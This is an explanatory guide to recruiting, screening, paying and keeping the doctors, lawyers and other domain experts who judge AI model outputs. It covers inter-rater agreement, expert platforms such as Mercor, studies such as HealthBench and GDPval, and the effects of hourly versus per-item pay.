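# Recruiting and keeping domain experts who evaluate AI systems

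## What expert feedback on AI is for and who provides it

Companies that build AI systems ask doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to judge the systems' output. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then write answers to what users type. A *domain expert* is a person with professional training or long experience in the field an answer belongs to. An *evaluator* is anyone who gives feedback on a model's output, expert or not. The *developer* is the organisation that wants the feedback, whether it hires evaluators itself or goes through a platform.

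Much of the feedback on AI has come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and need no particular qualification. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) describe crowd workers as fast and cheap but variable in quality, and domain experts as good but expensive and scarce. 科技迷M (2026) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language feature on the people who do this work, that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because running code shows whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write down what good work looks like.

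### One answer about heartburn

Someone who asks a chatbot "How do I know if it's heartburn?" may be having a heart attack, because the two can feel alike. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered this question with a list of signs. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen physicians with US licences to review that answer and 887 others. The chatbots date from late 2024 and have long since been replaced by newer models, but the procedure is still a good example of what expert evaluators do.

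Each physician worked through a spreadsheet in which each row showed a patient's question and one chatbot's answer, without the chatbot's name. The physician marked the answer "acceptable" if it met the standard of a written answer from a board-certified doctor in the relevant specialty, and "problematic" if it did not, then scored it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The physician also tagged each problematic answer with what was wrong with it, such as unsafe advice, missing information, or a failure to ask the questions a doctor would ask before advising. The spreadsheet also had a column for comments.

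The physician objected that the heartburn answer gave false assurance by telling readers that certain sensations were unlikely to come from the heart. The study lists a missed heart attack as the worst outcome. A layperson would probably have seen a clear and sensible list. The researchers received a verdict, a number, some tags and a comment on the answer. From 888 such evaluations, they calculated that the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Anthropic's Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama.

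### The forms feedback takes

Developers also ask for *pairwise comparisons*, in which the evaluator reads two outputs and picks the better one. This is quick, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide what a rating of "4" means. But it only ranks the outputs relative to each other, so a physician may prefer one answer about heartburn to another while thinking both are dangerous.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points, for scoring an output. An invented example of a criterion for the heartburn question is "tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm or jaw". OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all. In HealthBench, doing well on one criterion can make up for doing badly on another, so an answer can omit the one warning that matters and still score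 well unless the physician who wrote the rubric gave that warning enough weight. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. Software does the routine grading in both tests, so much of the experts' judgement goes into the criteria, and a badly chosen criterion affects the results of every model tested.

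A *written critique* explains in prose what is wrong. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* gives the example of a law professor who reviews a model's memo as she would a junior lawyer's. A *correction* supplies the answer the model should have given. The expert often writes the question too. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes professionals who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers.

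### Three uses, and what a mistake costs in each

**Training.** A developer can train a model to imitate corrected answers directly. With pairwise comparisons, the developer usually fits a second model to predict which answer evaluators would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rubrics can be used similarly, with an automatic grader awarding the points. A single wrong judgement among thousands will probably have little effect, but training picks up consistent patterns, including consistent errors. If physicians tend to prefer the more reassuring of two answers, the model will learn to reassure every user who asks.

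When expert feedback is used to measure a model, a mistake doesn't change the model but does change what people believe about it. The developer may release a model that has not improved, or drop the better of two candidates. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where each case is one answer judged against one criterion. Reducing such a disagreement to a single "correct" label means counting a model as wrong when it agrees with the minority physician. The paper also cites an earlier result that if the reference labels are only 70% reproducible, an AI system's measured accuracy against them can range from 40% to 100%.

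Experts look for dangerous failures in AI systems, a task engineers often call red-teaming. An average score is of little help because the aim is to find the rare answer that could kill someone. Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician wrote that advice into the rubric beforehand, although the ways to give bad advice are practically endless. Approving a dangerous answer is also worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous answer may reach the public, while a false alarm takes someone an afternoon to check.

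One expert judgement can greatly change an AI system's measured failure rate. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 variants, and asked it to choose among four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the reference levels. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But those 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma produced 28 of the 33 errors. Had the physicians placed the asthma cases one level lower, the emergency failure rate would have dropped from 52% to 5 in 32, or about 16%. This calculation from the published counts is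 an illustration and doesn't question the physicians' judgement; Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients.

### Agreement and correctness

Developers who cannot check a judgement directly often ask several experts and see whether they match. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different evaluators give the same judgement on the same item. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for two evaluators, is

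$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of items on which they match and $P_e$ the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two physicians each accept 90 of 100 answers and match on 84. Chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. The 84% was nearly all luck.

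*DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. Physicians gave most conversations a 4 or a 5, so their scores were close together, but they could not reliably rank one conversation above another.

A high kappa does not mean the judgements are right. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) separates reliability (evaluators apply a scheme consistently) from validity (the scheme captures what it should). Evaluators may agree because the guidelines are crude, because experts with similar backgrounds share a blind spot, or because a tight deadline pushes everyone towards the same superficial reading. The three physicians in the triage study reached a very high kappa of 0.90 (in a version for more than two evaluators), but they all worked from a set of clinical guidelines that one of them had compiled. This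 is a sensible way to set a reference standard, but it means that their agreement partly reflects the shared guidelines and that the standard depends on the quality of those guidelines.

Disagreement is also not a reliable sign of bad evaluators. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Consistent differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so dismissing the harshest and most lenient graders would have changed very little. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and nearly all cases had just two graders.

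### How developers reach experts

As of 2026, experts provide feedback to AI developers through four main routes, which differ in the intermediary, if any, between them. The table shows the typical arrangement for each route, but developers seldom publish the terms of direct contracts or institutional partnerships.

| Route | Who employs or engages the expert | Who pays | Who instructs |
|---|---|---|---|
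| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer's own staff |
| Expert platform | The platform, commonly as an independent contractor | The platform, out of the developer's fee | The platform's project team, to the developer's requirements |
| Partnership with an institution | The hospital, university or firm where the expert already works | The institution, sometimes with the developer's money | Institution and developer, through an agreed protocol |
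| Unpaid or authorship-based collaboration | Nobody, for this work | Nobody; the return is authorship or a contribution to the field | The researchers who lead the study |

Platforms are the most visible source of expert feedback. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Its chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, Dagens PS reports, though he has an interest in reporting high demand. Surge AI supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Handshake AI connects students, graduates and professionals with technical training projects, and on Prolific, a British platform that also serves academic researchers, experts now make up 30% of participants,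 according to PYMNTS's summary of a Bloomberg report.

Mercor's own pages show how the arrangement works, though other platforms may differ. The expert signs standard terms with Mercor and cannot negotiate individual clauses. Mercor's job listing *Expert Model Trainer* offers independent-contractor status and weekly payment. A project lead at Mercor handles onboarding and questions, while the client's needs determine whether a project continues, pauses or ends. The expert may never learn who the client is. 科技迷M describes a writer who drafted model answers and criteria alongside several hundred others, and whose managers spoke only of "the client". Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* forbids contractors who do know the client from suggesting on their profiles that they worked there. An October 2024 version of Mercor's *Terms of service* also barred workers, for two years afterwards,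 from taking jobs with clients they met through Mercor. A physician who finds an instruction ambiguous therefore probably has to ask an intermediary, who may not know what the developer wants the answer for.

Some experts evaluate AI systems as co-authors of the study. All fifteen physicians who judged the chatbot answers for Draelos and colleagues co-wrote the paper, and they developed the evaluation scheme through group discussion. The three physicians who set the triage reference levels are also co-authors of their study. In both studies, outside researchers examined commercial products, so the companies that built the chatbots did not direct the evaluators.

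### Buying a judgement one cannot make

Whichever route it takes, the developer is paying for a judgement it cannot make itself. Its engineers need a physician to tell them that the heartburn answer was dangerous, so they also struggle to tell a careful verdict from a careless one. Economists call this kind of service a credence good. Car repair is a standard example, because the customer relies on the mechanic both to say what work is necessary and to do it. A second opinion helps somewhat, but it doubles the cost, and the two experts may disagree. Draelos and colleagues had the capacity for only one physician per question, so they could not compare any verdict with a second one.

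Four things can go wrong. First, the developer may have the wrong people, such as a dermatologist who has not assessed chest pain since medical school or an applicant with an invented licence.

A qualified evaluator may put in too little effort. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, where the payer cannot see how hard someone worked, so the worker can save effort without penalty. Survey respondents are known for *satisficing*, or giving the first answer that will do, and Eckman and colleagues suggest that labelling may be more prone to such problems because it is so repetitive. This inference comes from surveys and general labelling work, not from studies of physicians who judge AI. The payer can also cause low effort. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications freelancer whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, then paid nothing for work that ran over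 the limit.

Careful, qualified experts can also make **honest errors**. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsy twice. For atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, they matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

The last is **dishonest reporting**, where the evaluator submits a judgment she doesn't believe. She may want to finish sooner or match what she thinks a reviewer expects, or she may pass off a chatbot's opinion as her own. Mercor's grounds for removing logged hours include using AI where a project prohibits it and leaving timers running while idle. The company evidently expects some of both, though the list doesn't show how common either is.

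Any of the four can make the same spreadsheet entry: "acceptable", 4, no comment, but they need different remedies. Stricter screening would keep out the dermatologist but would not make a bored cardiologist read to the end, and a bonus for effort would not correct a physician who is careful but mistaken.

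## Finding and screening qualified evaluators

Screening is meant to keep out people who are wrong for the work, such as an applicant with an invented licence or a dermatologist who hasn't assessed chest pain in years. A full process consists of finding candidates, checking their credentials, interviewing, training and testing them, giving them a paid trial and then admitting them. Few programmes include every step, and some change the order. At each step, a programme may keep someone who judges badly, and someone who would have judged well may fail or give up. Developers rarely learn about the good evaluators they lost, though they sometimes discover the bad ones they kept.

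### Finding candidates

The cheapest method is to filter the members of an existing platform. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, recruited 92 "domain experts" on Prolific. Those who judged medical items had graduate degrees in medicine, nursing or health sciences. All lived in the United States, earned about $14 an hour and had an average of about 2,500 approved submissions. Such a filter finds people who have a relevant degree and do many online studies, so it probably misses busy specialists such as cardiologists.

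Platforms that need rarer experts pay for referrals. Mercor gives a referrer 20% of what the recruit earns, up to a cap, and Mercor's *Know great people?* advertises $250 to $15,000 per referral. The referrer gets nothing unless the company hires the candidate and the candidate starts billable work. Because the reward depends on hiring and hours, a referrer who knows that a colleague reads carelessly loses little by recommending him, unless Mercor drops him early.

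Referrals can help because the referrer knows things that a CV leaves out. But Mercor lets anyone, including people who have never worked there, refer up to 100 candidates a day, far more than one person can vouch for. It has a dispute procedure for candidates who don't recognise their referrer. Mercor advertises that referred candidates are ten times more likely to get hired, but doesn't say who they are compared with. The figure could also just reflect that people refer candidates who obviously fit.

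The bonuses may also put good candidates off. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, they contributed to a flood of LinkedIn posts and to speculation that the whole thing was a scam. The reporter found that it wasn't, but a cautious senior lawyer may not look into it closely enough to learn that.

### Checking credentials

A credential check establishes who someone is and what they have done. Mercor requires a government-issued ID and a short selfie video, in most cases again for each new offer. This makes it harder to hand an account to someone else. Mercor's *ID Verification* says the separate background check covers employment and education. However, Mercor's description of that check lists criminal records, sanctions lists, litigation and, for finance and legal roles, professional disciplinary databases, but doesn't mention confirming degrees. A developer that relies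 on evaluators' medical licences would do well to ask who has checked them.

Even a genuine licence only shows that its holder once met a general standard, so it would not exclude the dermatologist. Checks also lose people whose careers are hard to document. Mercor asks for a seven-year address history and does not refund the cost of documents, which is a bigger nuisance for a doctor who has trained in four countries than for someone who has stayed in one city.

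### Interviews, including those conducted by AI

For *MENLO* (2025), a project that rates how native-like chatbot answers sound in 47 languages, subject specialists gave each prospective expert a 30-minute language interview. An interviewer who knows the field can expose bluffing by asking follow-up questions about vague answers. But each interview takes up another expert's time, and the developer is short of experts.

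Mercor interviews candidates with an AI system and offers no human alternative. Mercor's *AI Interview* explains that the system asks role-specific questions for about 20 minutes, transcribes the answers and evaluates them. Mercor staff then review the interview, Fortune (2026) reports. Candidates may retake the interview up to three times and must not use a chatbot to write their answers. The interview is in English unless the listing specifies otherwise, and the AI may interrupt after a long silence.

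Some of the best evidence on whether such interviews pick better people comes from junior technical jobs. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of its authors. In one, 1,108 candidates completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, while others saw only the CV and an automated score for it. A hiring manager who did not know which group a candidate came from passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. In the other experiment, where the AI interview was part of an ordinary hiring process, the gap was 20 percentage points, but with only 70 finalists the standard error was almost 12.

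In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed an interview had listed a required skill that, according to the AI's rating, they could not demonstrate at all. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings.

A developer recruiting physicians would probably gain less from the report, because in the platform's past data it improved predictions of who would pass the final interview far more for junior candidates than for others, whose CVs already revealed more. Aka and colleagues also had no measure of how well anyone worked after being hired. Three-quarters of the people invited to the interview never completed it, and each extra year of experience made dropping out slightly more likely. Aka and colleagues cite *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a study of roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology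 jobs. In that study, requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and the losses were concentrated among women and the most qualified.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with 70,000 applicants. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and no less productive once hired. Jabarian and Henkel link this to the AI's more consistent questioning. But these were entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, as ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) notes, and much of that work is talking fluently. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, also identifies the risk that a fluent interview can reward a communication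 style unrelated to the job. A toxicologist who pauses to think and is speaking her third language could do badly in an AI interview but be very good at judging a chatbot's advice on poisons. This is an inference, since none of these experiments covered senior professionals or people hired to evaluate AI.

### Training, tests and paid trials

Training is most useful on the hard cases. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, expert panels collected clearly good, clearly bad and hard-to-score texts, then wrote short instructions on how to reason about the hard ones. These instructions should make evaluators more consistent, though they may also teach them to repeat the panel's opinions. Unpaid training also loses people. Mercor does not pay candidates who attend its "Rubric Academy" while applying, and a surgeon with a full schedule is more likely to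 skip it than someone between jobs.

The simplest test checks knowledge. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) required people to answer at least seven of ten background questions correctly, without looking anything up, before they could judge videos about research papers. Passing shows that someone can follow the subject, but not that they can tell a good explanation from a poor one.

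A stricter test compares a candidate's judgements with reference answers. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas between values, required candidates to score 85 out of 100 on a written exam, then label 50 samples and agree with a gold standard at a kappa above 0.75. This tests judgement, but it treats the gold standard as correct on a subject where reasonable people disagree.

That threshold is demanding. If there were only two labels, each used half the time, a candidate would have to match the gold standard on at least 44 of 50 items to get a kappa above 0.75. The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so a typical one of them, graded against a colleague's answers, would match on about 39 and fail. Chance also affects who passes. On the same assumptions, someone who would match 90% of the time in the long run fails a 50-item test about 23% of the time, while someone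 who would match only 80% of the time passes about 10% of the time. These are rough illustrations, not results from *D2VBench*. A developer can reduce the problem by testing on items where experts already agree and by reading the reasons failed candidates give for their answers.

A trial on real work comes closest to the job itself. *Xpertbench* (2026), a Chinese-led benchmark of expert tasks, required candidates to pass an exam in their field and then complete a trial under the same instructions as the real project. According to Mercor's *Work Trials*, the company's trials usually take four to six hours and pay a fixed fee. The project lead decides who passes, and Mercor can withhold payment for incomplete or low-effort work. Each person gets one trial and no individual feedback, so a good lawyer who fails by misreading an ambiguous instruction can't try again and isn't told why. A trial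 can also pass someone who works hard during it but makes little effort afterward. Only later checks, such as golden questions, will catch that person.

Some candidates leave at the admission stage, when they receive the contract. Laura Kittel, an academic whom Mint interviewed, understood Mercor's contract to give a client rights to her existing and future papers. When she tried to amend it, an AI assistant called Melvin told her she could not. Mercor says the terms cover only material that contractors choose to use in their project. Even so, a scholar who wants to protect their work might turn down the contract after passing every test.

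### GDPval from recruitment to cost

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real professional work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering, and describes its recruitment in unusual detail. OpenAI recruited professionals to write the tasks, each consisting of a request and a finished piece of work that answers it. Every writer had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, which favours people who rose through an organisation over specialists who stayed in hands-on work. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed to the full set of 1,320 tasks, and each occupation had at least five professionals.

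Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, someone from the occupation judged whether it was realistic and feasible, and another expert worked with the writer until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also flagged possible faults, which the writers could ignore.

Additional experts from each occupation graded work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. They received the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices in writing. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues give no separate figures for these graders' experience.

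Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The measure gives a score of 1 if the model's work wins, 0 if the human's wins and 0.5 for a tie, then calculates

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over pairs of grades $H_1$ and $H_2$. This gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie. A grader who called everything a tie would therefore score at least 50%, so 71% is less impressive than it sounds, and the five-point gap between experts and software is larger than it looks. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how serious GPT-5's losses were, 23% of the ratings held that the model's work had in fact been better.

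Grading takes a long time. The first time an expert graded a given question, it took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 by using the median wage for each occupation. They took three samples of each model's work on each task and had three experts grade each sample, which makes nine comparisons per task. For one model, the load is

- 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons
- 1,980 × 109 minutes, or about 3,600 hours
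- 1,980 × $86, or about $170,000

The hours are an upper bound because the 109 minutes apply only to an expert's first grading of a question. An expert who returns to the same question has already read the request, the reference files and probably the human's answer, so the next sample should take less time. Ranking several pieces of work in one sitting saves more time.

The dollar figure, by contrast, could be too low. It implies about $47 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. They describe the experts as "well compensated" but do not state what they paid, and they thank vendors, who presumably charged fees too. At Mercor's advertised average pay of $106 an hour, for example, 3,600 hours would cost about $380,000. The study compared seven models.

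### Doing the work and judging it

OpenAI picked its task reviewers mainly from experts who had written excellent tasks. This is a sensible way to start, but it assumes that people who write good tasks can also judge other people's.

Doing professional work and evaluating it are overlapping but different skills. A lawyer drafting a memo can choose one approach, but a lawyer evaluating memos has to be fair to approaches she would never take, apply someone else's criteria, and hold the fortieth memo to the same standard as the first. She also has to explain what is wrong in words an engineer can use. Teachers, examiners and journal editors practise this regularly, while a brilliant litigator may not have done it for years. Some professional knowledge can also make evaluation harder, for instance when a medical specialist no longer notices that a patient would misunderstand a sentence.

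Little evidence exists on how closely domain knowledge and skill at evaluation are related. The pathologists who often contradicted their own earlier readings of borderline biopsies show that qualified people can be inconsistent, but they were diagnosing tissue rather than judging AI. No study appears to have measured both skills in the same professionals and reported how well one predicts the other, though a programme like *Xpertbench*, which tests both knowledge and annotation, would have the data to do so. Until someone does, a developer is safer requiring the credential and then choosing evaluators by a trial evaluation rather than by years of experience.

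### Who accepts the work

Screening can only select from the people who apply. Mint describes a 61-year-old car journalist who had lost his job and now spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written articles, a 30-year-old video editor, and a lawyer with her own practice who takes AI work in slow months. None of them had a full schedule of professional work. A reporter chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common such evaluators are. Survey data is available for general data workers, who are not experts. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), 74% of those surveyed were between 18 and 34, and 83% worked on platforms mainly out of financial necessity. Expert panels may also lean towards people who are early in their careers, between jobs or retired, though higher pay could change that, as the next section discusses.

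An evaluator's country matters because professional standards differ. When a listing gives no location, Mercor assumes that candidates come from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Its *Expert Interviewer* listing also excludes people who work in the United States on an H-1B visa or under STEM OPT, an extended work authorisation for science and engineering graduates on student visas. About 61% of the *Xpertbench* contributors came from China's leading research institutions and elite specialist universities. Experts from such institutions may write excellent questions, but a model trained on their work may suit a teaching hospital better than a rural clinic.

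Some programmes deliberately select for attitude to AI. FutureHouse's *Join our evals team!*, a call for biologists to evaluate the organisation's research tools, lists an interest in using AI to speed up discovery among its qualifications. *Eye of Judgement* selected only experts who already used language models. People familiar with AI may spot its typical failures more quickly, but they may also forgive them more readily. A biologist who thinks such tools are overrated is unlikely to apply. The effect of familiarity may also change as people do the work. The lawyer in Mint's report says that the work taught her the limitations of AI.

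Hiring more people from the same pool does not remove this kind of bias. If a share $a$ of a profession would accept the work, the panel's average score differs from the profession's by

$$\bar{y}_A - \bar{y} = (1 - a)(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_R)$$

where $\bar{y}_A$ is the average score that accepters would give, $\bar{y}_R$ the average that refusers would give, and $\bar{y}$ the average for the whole profession. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of lawyers would accept, and that they would rate a model's memos 4.0 on average where the others would say 3.5. The panel is then too generous by 0.49 points, whether it has ten members or a thousand. A larger panel only makes the wrong number more precise.

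Developers rarely know $\bar{y}_R$, because the people who refuse don't rate anything. They can approximate it by paying a few reluctant professionals well for one afternoon and comparing their scores with the panel's. At least, they can record career stage, country, employment and attitude to AI. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on that training method, still lists who produces the preference data among the field's open problems.

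### One trusted expert or a panel

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single domain expert, instead of a panel, as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good. The advice comes from experience, not data, but the reasoning is sound for a narrow product. One lawyer who reviews every contract summary applies one standard, and the engineers know whom to ask. A single expert also costs less because there is less grading to pay for. One grader per sample would cut GDPval's load from 1,980 comparisons to 660, or at most about 1,200 hours.

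When only one expert evaluates a system, nobody can tell her mistakes from her standards. Several evaluators can correct one another's mistakes. For example, if three hypothetical evaluators were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. In practice, errors are often related, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. A majority vote is also unsuitable where the profession itself is divided. If a third of physicians would send a patient to hospital and two-thirds would not, the developer needs to know about that split, which a majority vote would hide just as a single expert's judgment would.

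*MENLO* combined the two approaches. An outside vendor supplied three annotators per language, and for 43 of the 47 languages the researchers also hired and closely trained one expert each, who commented on the guidelines. Comparing the expert's labels with the vendor's exposed severe errors and blind spots. A developer with less money could have one expert grade everything and two more grade a random tenth. With GDPval's numbers, that would take 792 comparisons, or at most about 1,440 hours, and would still give an estimate of how often the experts disagree.

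## What pay and recognition do to participation

Evaluation work tends to attract people with spare time, and developers that also want busy people usually start by offering more money. In the most comparable experiments, money did bring in more experts, though fewer than the amounts might suggest. A small payment in advance sometimes increased participation when the promise of a larger payment had not.

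### Advertised and received pay

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists the median hourly rate each AI training platform advertises in each field, based on the platforms' public job boards. The table shows the best- and worst-paying platforms on 4 December 2026, followed by the pay ranges in Mercor's own adverts in September, as Dagens PS reported them.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Mercor's range |
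|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | $110–250 (doctors) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $60–150 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | $60–180 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | – |

The platform medians cover roles anywhere in the world, so part of the gap reflects local wages. But the gap is still wide among roles open to US residents, where the median for law, medicine and finance combined is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In mathematics and science, the median across all platforms is $90.

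Some individual adverts offer more. PYMNTS mentions $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Surge AI offers up to $1,000 for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. Rates don't depend only on professional licences. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports offers of up to $150 for poets.

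Figures for what experts receive are scarcer, but Mercor's $4 million a day allows a rough estimate. Divided among the roughly 30,000 people who, according to 科技迷M, work on its platform in a given week, it comes to about $930 each per week, or a little over eight hours' work at Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour. Individuals vary widely around that average, but evaluation looks like a side job for most of them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes a San Francisco doctor who treats children in hospital and also logs 10 hours a week of this work.

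An hourly rate is no guarantee of hours. The writer in 科技迷M's feature was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when her project paused after two days. A few days later, a manager told the group that the project was over. Some experts also spend time that nobody pays for, on interviews, tests and onboarding. If $w$ is the advertised rate, $h_p$ the paid hours and $h_u$ the unpaid ones, the expert really earns

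$$w_{\text{real}} = \frac{w\,h_p}{h_p + h_u}$$

per hour. As an illustration, a lawyer on $100 an hour who spends three unpaid hours getting started and then works ten paid hours earns about $77 an hour. If the project ends after four paid hours, she earns $57.

Some workers report very low pay or unpaid work. Dagens PS, citing a Finnish broadcaster, reports that a company promised Swedish-language data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. It also mentions a worker who says a platform closed their account over alleged cheating, which they deny, and left $3,000 of work unpaid. These individual complaints mostly concern ordinary labelling, so they don't show how often experts have such trouble, but a doctor who looks up a platform before signing up will find them.

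Developers pay more than experts receive because the platform keeps a share. Mercor's gross revenue reached a yearly rate of $2 billion in June, and the $4 million a day it pays experts is about $1.5 billion a year. Very roughly, then, the platform keeps a quarter of what the developer pays, so an expert who receives $150 an hour would cost the developer about $200.

### What an hour is worth to the expert

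In May 2024 the median US lawyer earned about $73 an hour and the median physician at least $115, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mercor's pay ranges for the two professions run from slightly below those figures to about twice as much. One of Mercor's doctors told Fast Company that the hourly rate matches his pay as a physician, Dagens PS reports.

The same hourly rate is worth less to a contractor than to an employee. A US contractor pays both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll taxes, and gets no health insurance or paid leave. For a lawyer with her own firm, pay for evaluation work compares better with her usual rate than it first appears. She may bill clients several hundred dollars an hour, but rent, insurance and the search for clients all come out of that.

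Whether an expert takes part depends mostly on what she would otherwise do with the hour. In a slow month, a lawyer may give up nothing by reviewing a model's memos for $80 an hour. A surgeon with a full schedule gives up an operation or an evening at home, and $250 may not be enough. So a higher rate will bring in some busier experts, but it will also bring in more who already had time, and the developer pays the new rate to everyone.

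### By the hour, by the item, or for being available

Evaluation tasks vary a lot in length. A physician may need a few minutes to evaluate a conversation about a sore throat and an hour and a half for one about a patient on nine drugs. Physicians paid a flat fee per task earn less per hour on the long ones, whereas with hourly pay the project covers the extra time.

Suppose half of a physician's conversations take 20 minutes and half take 100, and she can earn either $120 an hour or $120 per conversation. Both rates pay the same on average. At the hourly rate, she earns $40 for a short conversation and $200 for a long one, so she loses no money by reading the difficult one properly. But she could also spend 30 minutes on the short one, and the developer would have trouble telling. This is why platforms that pay by the hour track working time. Mint reports that Mercor's contractors must install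 time-tracking software, which the company also uses to catch people who let an AI write their critiques.

If the physician is paid per conversation, she earns $360 an hour on the short ones and $72 an hour on the long ones. She no longer has a reason to work slowly, but she has a good reason to skip the long conversations or rush through them in 40 minutes, and those are probably the ones where the developer most needs a doctor.

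A time limit can turn hourly pay into item pay without anyone saying so. If the developer pays for at most 60 minutes per conversation, an expert again earns $120 for one that takes 100 minutes. The communications freelancer whose client stopped paying for overruns was in this position. A developer that wants item pay can avoid the worst underpayment by grouping items by expected length and pricing each group separately, or by letting experts ask for more time on hard items.

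Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of models' regional knowledge in 91 languages, publish an item-pay scheme in full. Their contributors were native speakers who collected exam questions, not experts judging answers, but the arithmetic would apply to any item work. For up to 2,000 questions, the payment is

$$P = N\,(r + b)\,m$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $r$ a base rate that rises in steps from $0.50 to $0.70 as $N$ grows. The bonus $b$ is $0.05 if the source exam needs manual parsing, and the multiplier $m$ is 1.05 for one or two subjects and 1.10 for more.

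Once a contributor reaches the next step, the higher rate applies to all their questions, so a small difference in volume can change the payment considerably. Someone with 500 questions from one subject and no parsing gets $262.50, while someone with 501 gets $315.63, about $53 more for one question. Beyond 2,000 questions, the scheme adds $50 per extra thousand, or five cents a question, so a contributor with 3,000 good questions has little financial reason to submit the last thousand. The parsing bonus provides extra pay for items that take longer, but it is the same five cents whether the exam is neatly typed or a bad scan.

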